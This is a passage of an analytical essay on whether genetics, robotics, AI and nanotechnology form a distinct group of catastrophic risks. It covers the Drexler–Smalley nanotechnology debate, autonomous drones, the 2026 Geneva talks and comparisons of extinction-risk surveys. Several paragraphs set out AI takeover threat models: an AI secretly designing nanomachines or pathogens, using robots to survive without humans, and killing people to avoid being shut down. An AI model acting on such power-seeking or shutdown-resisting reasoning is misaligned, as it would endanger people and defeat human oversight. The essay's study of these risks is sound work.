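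Smalley's main objections were what he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. The atoms in a chemical reaction all affect one another, so he thought an assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction at once. The fingers that did this would be made of atoms too, and a space about a nanometre across does not have room for enough fingers. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers, so the machine often could not release them in the right place.

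Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms do not need separate fingers because chemical bonds already hold them. Many reactions involve only two partners, so a machine could hold one still and move the other. He also pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by joining small molecules in a set order. He and his colleagues argued that ribosomes could not work if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental problems.

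Rudy Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) introduced the final round of the debate, four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Responding to the comparison with living cells, Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but said that these work only in water and cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He added that a machine relying on enzymes would need a supply of them and ways to select the right one and to detect and replace damaged ones. If Drexler had in mind a similar chemistry that worked without water, Smalley asked him to say what it was.

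Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water, since biochemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes also work in other liquids. But this did not help Drexler's argument much, because those enzymes still could not make steel.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together. In a liquid, molecules collide at random and may react in the wrong place, but a machine could prevent most unwanted encounters. With well-chosen molecules, he expected about a million reactions a second, as reliable as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or choose another product.

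In the last letter, Smalley accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but said that it would usually be the wrong reaction, because the atoms have to follow a particular path and a few simple movements cannot guide them along it. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

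Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler never proposed. Smalley's final objection was better, because experiments have to settle how many reactions work under mechanical control, and in 2003 Drexler had mostly calculations. He also had no complete design. The writer Steven Edwards later complained that Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems*, describes a robot arm of four million atoms without specifying which atoms or how to put them together.

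### The 2006 review by the National Academies

Drexler had asked for an independent review of molecular manufacturing. In December 2003, Congress instead ordered the National Academies to review "molecular self-assembly", a different process. In self-assembly, molecules move at random until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water does when it freezes, without a machine putting them in place.

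The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the resulting review, concluded that self-assembly was certainly feasible for materials and simple devices, since industry already used it for both. The committee doubted that it could produce very complex objects, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors. If a product has n parts and each goes wrong with probability e, the share of perfect products is

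Y = (1 − e)^n

With one error per million parts, 99.9 percent of products with 1,000 parts would be perfect, but only 37 percent of those with a million parts. For a machine with a billion parts, like the assembler Drexler had imagined, the share would be practically zero. Building one would require either a far lower error rate or a way to find and fix mistakes, as living cells do.

The committee also considered Drexler's broader proposal and found that his arguments used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in experiments. It compared his work to the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable but not how to build it, and the tools for building it did not exist. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate, efficiency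 or range of reactions of such a system. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

This supported neither Smalley's "never" nor Drexler's confidence. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom. Researchers had already begun to do this with scanning tunnelling microscopes, which have a very sharp tip that moves across a surface and can remove single atoms. The committee calculated that if the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years, factories would reach atomic scale in about 40 years. But it said the actual course was unpredictable, partly because silicon transistors would stop working before they got that small.

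### Kurzweil's forecast and the experiments of 2026

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast "full molecular nanotechnology" by around 2025 and, in 2029, AI more intelligent than people. He expected people to need defences against dangerous nanomachines by the late 2010s.

The nanotechnology forecast was wrong. Richard Jones's *The slow road to digital matter*, written 20 years after Kurzweil's book, contrasts the huge progress in AI with Drexler's largely unrealised vision of nanotechnology. Jones, a physicist, has long argued that nanotechnology should imitate biology more than mechanical engineering.

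Jones considers three explanations. Many of Drexler's supporters blame a conservative scientific establishment that diverted the money to ordinary materials science. Jones finds this unconvincing because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a scientist's career, and the American dispute did not constrain researchers in other countries. He asks why China has not developed molecular nanotechnology if it is easy.

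He gives more weight to practical difficulties. In 2005 he listed six, and he thinks researchers have not made much progress on them since. His third explanation is that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from living cells. In a cell, everything is wet and in constant random motion, surfaces stick strongly to one another, and viscosity matters far more than momentum. Cells exploit these conditions, for example by letting molecules assemble themselves, but rigid gears and arms are poorly suited to them.

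This argument is strong against tiny robots that swim through the blood or live in the wild, including the replicators in the grey goo scenario. It is weaker against a sealed factory that works in a vacuum, where no liquid resists movement, although heat would still make the parts vibrate.

The field advanced in 2026, when CBN Nano Technologies, owned by a Canadian company that prints banknotes, reported experiments in mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical positioning to make chosen chemical reactions happen. The researchers prepared reactive sites on a hydrogen-covered silicon surface, then brought up molecules that each transferred a pair of carbon atoms to a chosen site. They repeated this at several sites in a pattern, and added pairs one after another to build carbon chains.

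*Frontiers of Longevity Science*, which includes a biography of one of the company's principal scientists, presents the work as completing "the progression from theoretical assessment to experimental demonstration". It also credits the company with the first removal of hydrogen, carbon and silicon atoms by mechanosynthesis. That seems too generous for silicon, because Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues reported in 2003 removing single silicon atoms from a surface and putting them back by mechanical contact with a microscope tip.

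*Mechanosynthesis*, another favourable account, appeared in a newsletter on cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Cryonicists have their own reason to hope for molecular machines, which might repair frozen tissue. The article points out that Drexler never denied that manufacturing would need many reactions, specialised tools and error correction, and says his dispute with Smalley was about something more fundamental.

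If the fundamental question is whether a machine can cause a chosen reaction by positioning molecules, the new experiments support Drexler. But Smalley's list of workable reactions is still short, and chains of carbon on silicon are very far from a machine with arms, a computer and the ability to make its own parts. A microscope that added one pair of carbon atoms every minute without a mistake would take about 950 years to place the billion atoms in Drexler's original assembler, compared with the 1,000 seconds he had allowed the assembler.

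### How AI could revive the risk

AI could help by searching through possible molecules and calculating which would react as intended, which might lengthen Smalley's list. It could also operate the microscopes. In 2022, I-Ju Chen and colleagues trained an AI system to move single silver atoms across a silver surface, work that otherwise takes an expert a lot of time and patience.

Protein design offers another route. Drexler suggested in his 2003 letters that engineers could start with self-assembling molecular machines that work in liquid, use them to gain limited control over where molecules react, and then use that control to build better machines. AI has since made the first step much easier.

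Some people who worry about advanced AI imagine a system that secretly designs diamond-like nanomachines that could spread like bacteria and kill everyone. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a sceptical investigation of this idea, calls Drexler's thesis an impressive first attempt given the computers of 1991, but notes that scientists have been extremely sceptical of his assembler designs.

Jones does not expect AI to solve the problem quickly. He thinks it might if politics were the only obstacle, but finds it unclear whether AI will help if the designs rest on a mistaken idea of how matter behaves at this scale. He may be underrating AI, because a system that understood chemistry well enough could abandon Drexler's designs and find better ones. But it would still have to test them. The 2006 committee complained about missing tools and experiments, and faster calculation removes only part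 of the resulting delay.

If AI did make molecular nanotechnology possible, most of the danger would depend on the AI. A system able to invent a working nanomachine in secret could probably design a dangerous microbe more easily, because microbes already copy themselves. Nanotechnology would then be one of several weapons the system could use. It would have a stronger case for a separate place on the list if people could use molecular machines without such a system, for instance if companies sold nanofactories. Earlier signs of this would be machines that build solid three-dimensional structures, run thousands of reactions in parallel, or make some of their own parts. No published experiment has come close to any of these.

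### Robotics as the physical arm of AI

Because GRAIN lists AI separately, its robotics category covers only the machines' bodies. A robot without much intelligence can injure the people near it, but it cannot plan to replace humanity.

AI can do great harm without robots by attacking computer networks, deceiving people or helping someone make a pathogen. But data centres need electricity, repairs and new chips, and people do most of the physical work that provides them. An AI system that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply. With enough capable robots, it could keep itself running. Robotics could therefore turn a survivable AI disaster into human extinction, even if robots posed little danger by themselves.

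Robots cannot yet do this. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, with 542,000 installed that year. Most repeat a few movements in a factory that engineers have arranged around them. General-purpose robots are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If that number doubled every year, it would reach a billion in about 16 years.

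Robots are improving quickly. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they made mistakes. In November 2025, Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW factory over about 11 months. That work was useful, but it was a single task in a fixed place, while running a power station or a chip factory involves thousands of tasks, many of them unexpected repairs. These examples are at least about a year old, so the best robots of late 2026 can probably do more.

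Connected robots also give malicious software a way to act physically. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker could use it to take over one robot, which could then infect others within Bluetooth range. A program that spread through millions of strong, mobile robots could injure people directly, which is worse than the nuisance Joy expected from self-copying programs. In 2025 there were far too few such robots to cause a global catastrophe, and manufacturers can fix flaws they know about.

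### Armed drones as weapons of mass destruction

Autonomous weapons are the clearest case of a danger that belongs to robotics, because they do not need very advanced AI. Once switched on, they can find and attack targets without further human decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that small armed drones of this kind could become weapons of mass destruction. An attack with a million piloted drones would need about a million pilots, but a few people could launch as many autonomous drones as they can buy.

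Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which palm-sized drones recognise people by their faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. A salesman in the film boasts that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, replied that the film relied on doubtful assumptions. It assumed that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for mass killing and then fail to keep them from terrorists, that terrorists could carry out large, coordinated attacks, and that nobody would have found an effective defence.

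The war in Ukraine has since shown that governments will mass-produce small armed drones, though mostly for use against soldiers and with human pilots. In early 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million that year for roughly $2.6 billion, under $600 each. At that price, $25 million would buy about 43,000 drones. If one in ten killed somebody, they would kill about 4,300 people. Killing a million people would take ten million drones and about $6 billion, which many governments could afford but no small group could.

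The one-in-ten figure is a guess. Both sides in Ukraine have used millions of drones, while estimates of military deaths from all weapons are in the hundreds of thousands, so the average drone kills far less than one person. Unprepared civilians would be easier targets than soldiers, who have jammers, nets and shelters. Jamming also works less well against autonomous drones, which do not need a radio link to a pilot. But people could stay indoors after the first attack, and someone would have to bring small drones close to the target because they can fly for only a short time.

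Ukraine showed that this is possible in June 2025, when its security service used trucks to smuggle 117 drones deep into Russia and attacked several air bases. But the operation took a professional intelligence service about 18 months to prepare, and an attack with tens of thousands of drones would be much harder to hide.

Scharre therefore seems right about terrorists, at least for now, while Russell's argument works better for governments. Drones also don't copy themselves, so Joy's first two premises both fit them badly. A drone attack might kill as many people as a nuclear bomb on a city, but a government would have to repeat it in many places or set off a wider war to cause a global catastrophe. Autonomous weapons could also do lasting political harm. Rulers have always needed soldiers, who can refuse to fire on their own people, but a government with enough reliable armed robots would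 no longer depend on soldiers' consent.

### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to develop international rules within two years. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding.

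According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the talks did not end until after four in the morning.

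Observers disagreed about the value of the result. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting, said it showed that diplomacy could still deliver concrete results in a divided world. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Ziegler (2026) stresses in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the delegates could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. As The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) points out, the countries that already have the technology are the reluctant ones, so a treaty without them would not cover many of the weapons that matter most.

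Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where one country could not block the rest. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, and most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not.

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require meaningful human control over each use of force. This would directly address Russell's concern, because a few people who have to approve every attack cannot launch a million at once. But compliance would be hard to verify. Although inspectors could count a country's drones, a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a government could remove the approval step with a software update.

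## Whether these are the largest catastrophic risks

Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could do more harm than nuclear weapons, but he gave no separate figures for them. Others have since ranked these dangers, or estimated their probabilities, alongside nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters. AI usually ranks first as a risk of human extinction, while nuclear war often ranks first as a risk of deaths on a very large scale. No other GRAIN technology consistently ranks near the top.

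### Bostrom's ranking of 2002

Bostrom listed eleven ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least probable. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. The third was that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down, the fourth was a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people), and the fifth was a genetically engineered disease. A grey goo accident was sixth. Natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming took the last three places.

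His case for putting nanotechnology first starts with a malicious person who releases replicators that destroy the living world. He thought such replicators would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, so there would probably be a period when nobody could stop an attack. Like Joy, he expected that they could be built without rare materials or large factories, which would make regulation hard. Even if defences came in time, states might race to build nanotechnological weapons, with a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis. Like Freitas, he worried less about accidents than about deliberate misuse.

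All of this concerns what would happen once molecular nanotechnology existed. The risk also depends on whether anyone can build it:

P(catastrophe) = P(the technology exists) × P(catastrophe, if it exists)

Suppose the technology, if developed, would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it has a 50 percent chance of arriving this century, the risk is 10 percent. If it has a 1 percent chance, the risk is 0.2 percent. Bostrom could therefore be right about how dangerous the machines would be and still have ranked them too high, because it is doubtful that they can be built. He offered the ranking tentatively, as a basis for discussion. He thought the total existential risk was at least 25 percent but gave no probability for any single item.

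### Five sets of estimates

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collected informal guesses from people at a conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford. In *Global Challenges* (2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, Pamlin and Armstrong gathered the best estimates they could find. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave his own judgements in *The Precipice* (2020).

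In a four-month tournament in 2022, 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, made predictions, tried to persuade one another and then revised their numbers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, presents them alongside the forecasts for other risks. The newest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

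| Source | Who gave the numbers | What they estimated | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | A million dead, a billion dead, extinction | To 2100 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Various earlier authors | "Infinite threshold" and "infinite impact" | 100 years (200 for climate) |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | Over 10% of people dead within five years; fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
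| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters, the public | Over 10% of people dead within five years | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 |

Pamlin and Armstrong used "infinite impact" to mean human extinction or a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation never recovers. A disaster, such as a pandemic that kills two billion people, reaches the "infinite threshold" if it is large enough to start a chain of events that could end in either outcome.

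The next table gives the numbers from the first four sources. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for mass death (or the infinite threshold) and the second is for extinction (or infinite impact). In the 2008 figures, mass death means a billion deaths. The 2022 column gives the superforecasters' medians.

| Risk | 2008 | 2015 | Ord, 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 5% / 5% | 0–10% / 0–10% | 10% | 2.13% / 0.38% |
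| Engineered pandemic | 10% / 2% | 1% / 0.01% | 3.3% | 0.8% / 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology: weapons | 10% / 5% | 0.8% / 0.01% (all uses) | None | None |
| Nanotechnology: accident | 1% / 0.5% | See above | None | None |
| Robotics | None | None | None | None |
| Nuclear war | 10% / 1% | 5% / 0.005% | 0.1% | 4% / 0.074% |
| Climate change | None | 5% / 0.01% | 0.1% | None |
| Natural pandemic | 5% / 0.05% | 5% / 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% / 0.0018% |
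| Asteroid or comet | None | 0.01% / 0.00013% | 0.0001% | 0.05% / 0.0043% (all natural hazards except disease) |
| Supervolcano | None | 0.002% / 0.00003% | 0.01% | See above |
| All causes | None / 19% | None | 16.7% | 9.05% / 1% |

The figures from 2008 and 2015 are now mainly of historical interest. Pamlin and Armstrong called theirs placeholders and described AI as the risk people knew least about. Even the tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

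The experts in the tournament were much more worried than the superforecasters. They gave AI a 12 percent chance of causing mass death and a 3 percent chance of causing extinction. For all causes together, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' medians as 20 percent for mass death and 6 percent for extinction.

Estimates differ widely even for natural hazards, which have the best data. Pamlin and Armstrong rated an asteroid about four times as likely as a supervolcano to have an infinite impact. Ord's figure for supervolcanoes is 100 times his figure for asteroids and comets combined, which 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* picks out as one of the surprises in his book.

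### Mass death and extinction

For the superforecasters of 2022, nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. But AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching figure for mass death gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to finish humanity off. The result is 18 percent for AI, just under 2 percent for nuclear war, about 1 percent for an engineered pandemic and 0.2 percent for a natural one. (These are ratios of medians, so no single forecaster need have held them.)

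Pamlin and Armstrong gave AI the same probability range for the threshold and for infinite impact, because they expected an AI capable of wrecking civilisation to be out of human control and capable of going further. A pandemic would leave roads, power stations and farmland intact, so survivors could rebuild. Their estimate for a natural pandemic falls from 5 percent for the threshold to 0.0001 percent for infinite impact.

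The tournament's sceptics doubted that AI would kill everyone. They argued that this would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach the millions of people who live in very remote places. The other side replied that an AI might kill people to stop them from shutting it down, or use up resources they need to survive. The sceptics' argument about remote places is good against an AI that only needs people out of its way, but it is weaker if the AI changes the whole environment, because people in remote places would then die without anyone having to find them.

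The GRAIN technologies seem less exceptional when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In the 2008 survey, the median respondent gave wars of all kinds a 98 percent chance of killing at least a million people by 2100, a natural pandemic 60 percent, nanotechnological weapons 25 percent and AI 10 percent. The superforecasters of 2022 also thought a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity was slightly more likely to be natural than engineered, although they rated an engineered pandemic more than five times as likely as a natural one to cause extinction.

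### How far ahead people look

The period matters as much as the threshold. These are the superforecasters' medians from 2022:

| By | AI, mass death | Nuclear war, mass death | AI, extinction | Nuclear war, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.50% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.38% | 0.074% |

They considered nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. They also gave natural hazards a higher chance than AI, at 0.0004 percent. For the period up to 2050, they considered AI more likely than either to cause extinction.

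The weapons for a nuclear war already exist, and the forecasts imply a fairly steady risk of mass death from one, between 0.05 and 0.07 percent a year. Most of the risk from AI depended on systems that nobody had built in 2022, so the forecasters placed it later. After the tournament, organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. Some of the low estimates came from doubt that such AI would arrive soon. But timing explains only part of the disagreement between the two groups, because their estimates were still far apart when they assumed the same date.

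### The forecasts of 2026

The 2026 survey used a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel considered two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

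| Median expert's chance that AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert assigned to AI. The median share was 67 percent with rapid progress and roughly 30 percent with slow progress.

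In the rapid scenario, the typical expert thinks AI is more dangerous than everything else combined. This comparison is at the level of mass death, where the superforecasters of 2022 ranked nuclear war above AI. AI has continued to improve quickly since the survey, so the slow scenario looks less plausible than it did, though the rapid one also requires great progress in robotics. The published highlights give no separate figures for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so they don't show how the other risks rank.

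The panel considered disasters much smaller than a global catastrophe far more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent.

### Why the numbers cannot be added

It is tempting to add the figures for the members of GRAIN and compare the sum with nuclear war. This fails partly because the categories overlap. If an AI system designed a virus that killed most of humanity, one forecaster might count it under AI, another under engineered pandemics and a third under both. For two risks A and B,

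P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and the surveys do not give the last term. The 2008 survey has a plainer overlap, since its figure for all wars includes nuclear wars. Pamlin and Armstrong also expected the risks to feed one another. AI could remove the need for central control of nanomachines, for example, and nanotechnology could give an AI more tools for gaining power.

The medians for separate causes also need not add up to the median for total risk. If three forecasters each put the total risk at 10 percent, but one attributes it all to AI, another to disease and the third to nuclear war, the median for each cause is zero. This effect may help explain why the superforecasters' medians for separate causes of extinction in the tournament sum to 0.47 percent, while their median for all causes was 1 percent.

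Forecasts from separate questions may contradict one another. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, an analysis built mainly on predictions from Metaculus, puts the probability of extinction from AI this century at 2.84 percent. If its six risks are independent, they combine to 4.26 percent. It also puts extinction from any cause at 1.77 percent, but the total cannot be lower than the probability for AI alone.

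Different surveys are even harder to combine because their definitions, dates and respondents differ. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Adding those chances would give at least 180 percent. Yet the panel of 2026 gave AI at most a 1 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, so the two groups probably meant catastrophes of very different sizes.

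### Who answers and how they are asked

People who attend a conference on catastrophic risk are likely to be worried about it already. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat their results with caution, and noted that they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* from February 2026 has the same selection problem. Its 59 respondents were attending a summit on existential security, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent. One commenter noted that AI ethicists with other concerns would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

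The usual reply is that specialists may worry more because they know more. The tournament was a good test of this because worried experts and sceptical outsiders exchanged arguments for months. But *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" between them. Either the arguments were not very persuasive or the disagreement rested on assumptions that a few months of discussion could not change.

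Individual forecasts also vary widely around the medians. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that seven of the 163 tournament forecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI put it at exactly zero. Among the others, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent. Public figures differ even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy as putting the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

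Small changes in a question's wording can also affect the answers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate was 5 percent when they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. It was 10 percent when the question specified that this would happen through a failure to control advanced AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The researchers did not all answer the same questions, but random differences between groups seem unlikely to explain a doubling.

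### No track record

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, so the tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. Those who did this best gave lower risks. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3 percent for AI experts as a whole. But five people is a tiny sample, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters know one another's views well. The ability to guess what colleagues think may have little bearing on how well someone can forecast the next 80 years.

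Both groups underestimated AI progress in their shorter-term forecasts, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9 percent. AI reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk where those rested on slow progress, but it does not show how likely a very capable AI is to kill people.

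### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

In his essay series "Exaggerating the Risks", the philosopher David Thorstad argues that writers on existential risk have published risk estimates far higher than their evidence supports. He thinks closer study has made extinction from climate change look very unlikely, and that the case for extinction from engineered disease lacks the detailed evidence such a striking claim needs. He also doubts that AI systems could improve themselves explosively, and thinks the argument that they would seek power over humanity has too little support.

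James Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* similarly criticizes Ord's total risk estimate of one in six. Fodor estimates the risk from AI at 0.0005 percent, 20,000 times lower than Ord's estimate.

Ord responds to worries about precision by saying that his numbers indicate only the right order of magnitude. That is a fair defence against small disagreements, but Fodor's estimate differs from his by more than four orders of magnitude. A better reply is that a very low estimate also needs evidence. No AI has yet caused a global catastrophe, but nobody has yet built an AI that could overpower humanity, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about what would happen if somebody did.

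Another reply is to divide the estimate into steps that critics can dispute separately. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for power-seeking AI by 2070, estimating the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 65 percent chance that advanced AI capable of planning would become feasible, an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to build it, and a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to make than dangerous ones that still looked attractive. He then gave a 65 percent chance that some systems would seek power in ways that did great damage, a 40 percent chance that this would grow until humanity permanently lost power, and a 95 percent chance that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these figures gives about 5 percent.

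Splitting the argument into steps makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't resolve it. Thorstad mainly disputes the reasons for expecting AI to seek power, and lowering the probability of that step from 65 percent to 1 percent brings the overall probability below 0.1 percent. Progress in AI since 2022 has considerably strengthened the case for the first two steps, but the later ones still depend on contested judgements about how such systems would behave.

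Thorstad has also argued that high risk makes it less valuable to prevent a catastrophe now, because another would probably follow. If the risk in every century is r, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is five if r is one in six. Eliminating this century's risk would add only one century. The main reply is that surviving this century could be worth an enormous amount if humanity becomes much safer after a few perilous centuries. Thorstad accepts this logic but doubts that the risk will fall that far.

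### Which members of GRAIN rank high

Of the four, only AI is fairly consistently rated among the largest extinction risks. It ranks first or joint first in the 2008 survey, in Ord's estimates and in the superforecasters' figures for 2100. Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI extends far above their estimates for any other risk on their list, but it also starts at zero.

Genetics has weaker support as one of the largest risks. Ord ranked engineered pandemics second among the risks he named, well above nuclear war, but the superforecasters put them below nuclear war at both levels of harm. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters broadly agree about the ratios between risks and differ only in the absolute numbers. That is roughly true of nuclear war and natural hazards, but not of AI. In Ord's figures, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. In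 the superforecasters' figures, it is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

Nanotechnology no longer ranks as high as it did in 2008, when estimates put the chance of extinction from its weapons at 5 percent, the same as for AI. Pamlin and Armstrong later put the chance of an infinite impact from nanotechnology at 0.01 percent, and the Metaculus-based analysis puts the chance of extinction at 0.245 percent, slightly below nuclear war. Neither Ord nor the tournament gave a separate estimate for it. Forecasters may have lowered their estimates or stopped asking about it, but in either case its old rank is poor evidence about the risk today.

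None of these sources gives a separate estimate for robotics. Bostrom came closest in a footnote, where he wrote that extermination in a conventional war with robots of roughly human ability was extremely improbable. Robots could still account for part of the figures for AI or war, but nobody has estimated how much.

AI accounts for most of the estimated extinction risk from the four technologies, so grouping them does not strengthen the case that the less risky ones are among the largest catastrophic risks. By Ord's figures, a group made up of AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes would also rank above nuclear war, because of AI.

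## How the grouping has steered research and funding

The fifth premise of the argument is that researchers and governments should study or restrain the four technologies together. Some people tried to do this after Joy's essay, while others used much the same list to raise money for the technologies or to oppose them. The main funders of work on catastrophic risk later considered each technology separately and chose to focus on AI and biology.

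A famous essay's influence is easy to overstate. Two organisations can list the same technologies independently, since almost anyone who worried about the future in the 2000s would have thought of genetic engineering and nanotechnology. A direct reply, a copied passage or a named backer is better evidence of influence.

### Relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Joy took his model from arms control. In Wired (2000), he praised the United States for giving up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. By his account, American officials had realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but terrorists and hostile states could then copy them easily. Treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. He hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons too would build a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

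For GNR, he wanted inspections of laboratories and computer networks, with new legal protection for the trade secrets that inspectors would see. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if they suffered for it. He expected strong resistance, because companies were developing GNR for commercial reasons and its civilian and military uses are hard to separate.

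The history is less encouraging than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever. The treaty had no routine inspections that might have exposed the programme.

Kurzweil replied in October 2000 with *Promise and Peril*, which argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also thought a broad ban would drive the work underground, to the people least likely to be careful.

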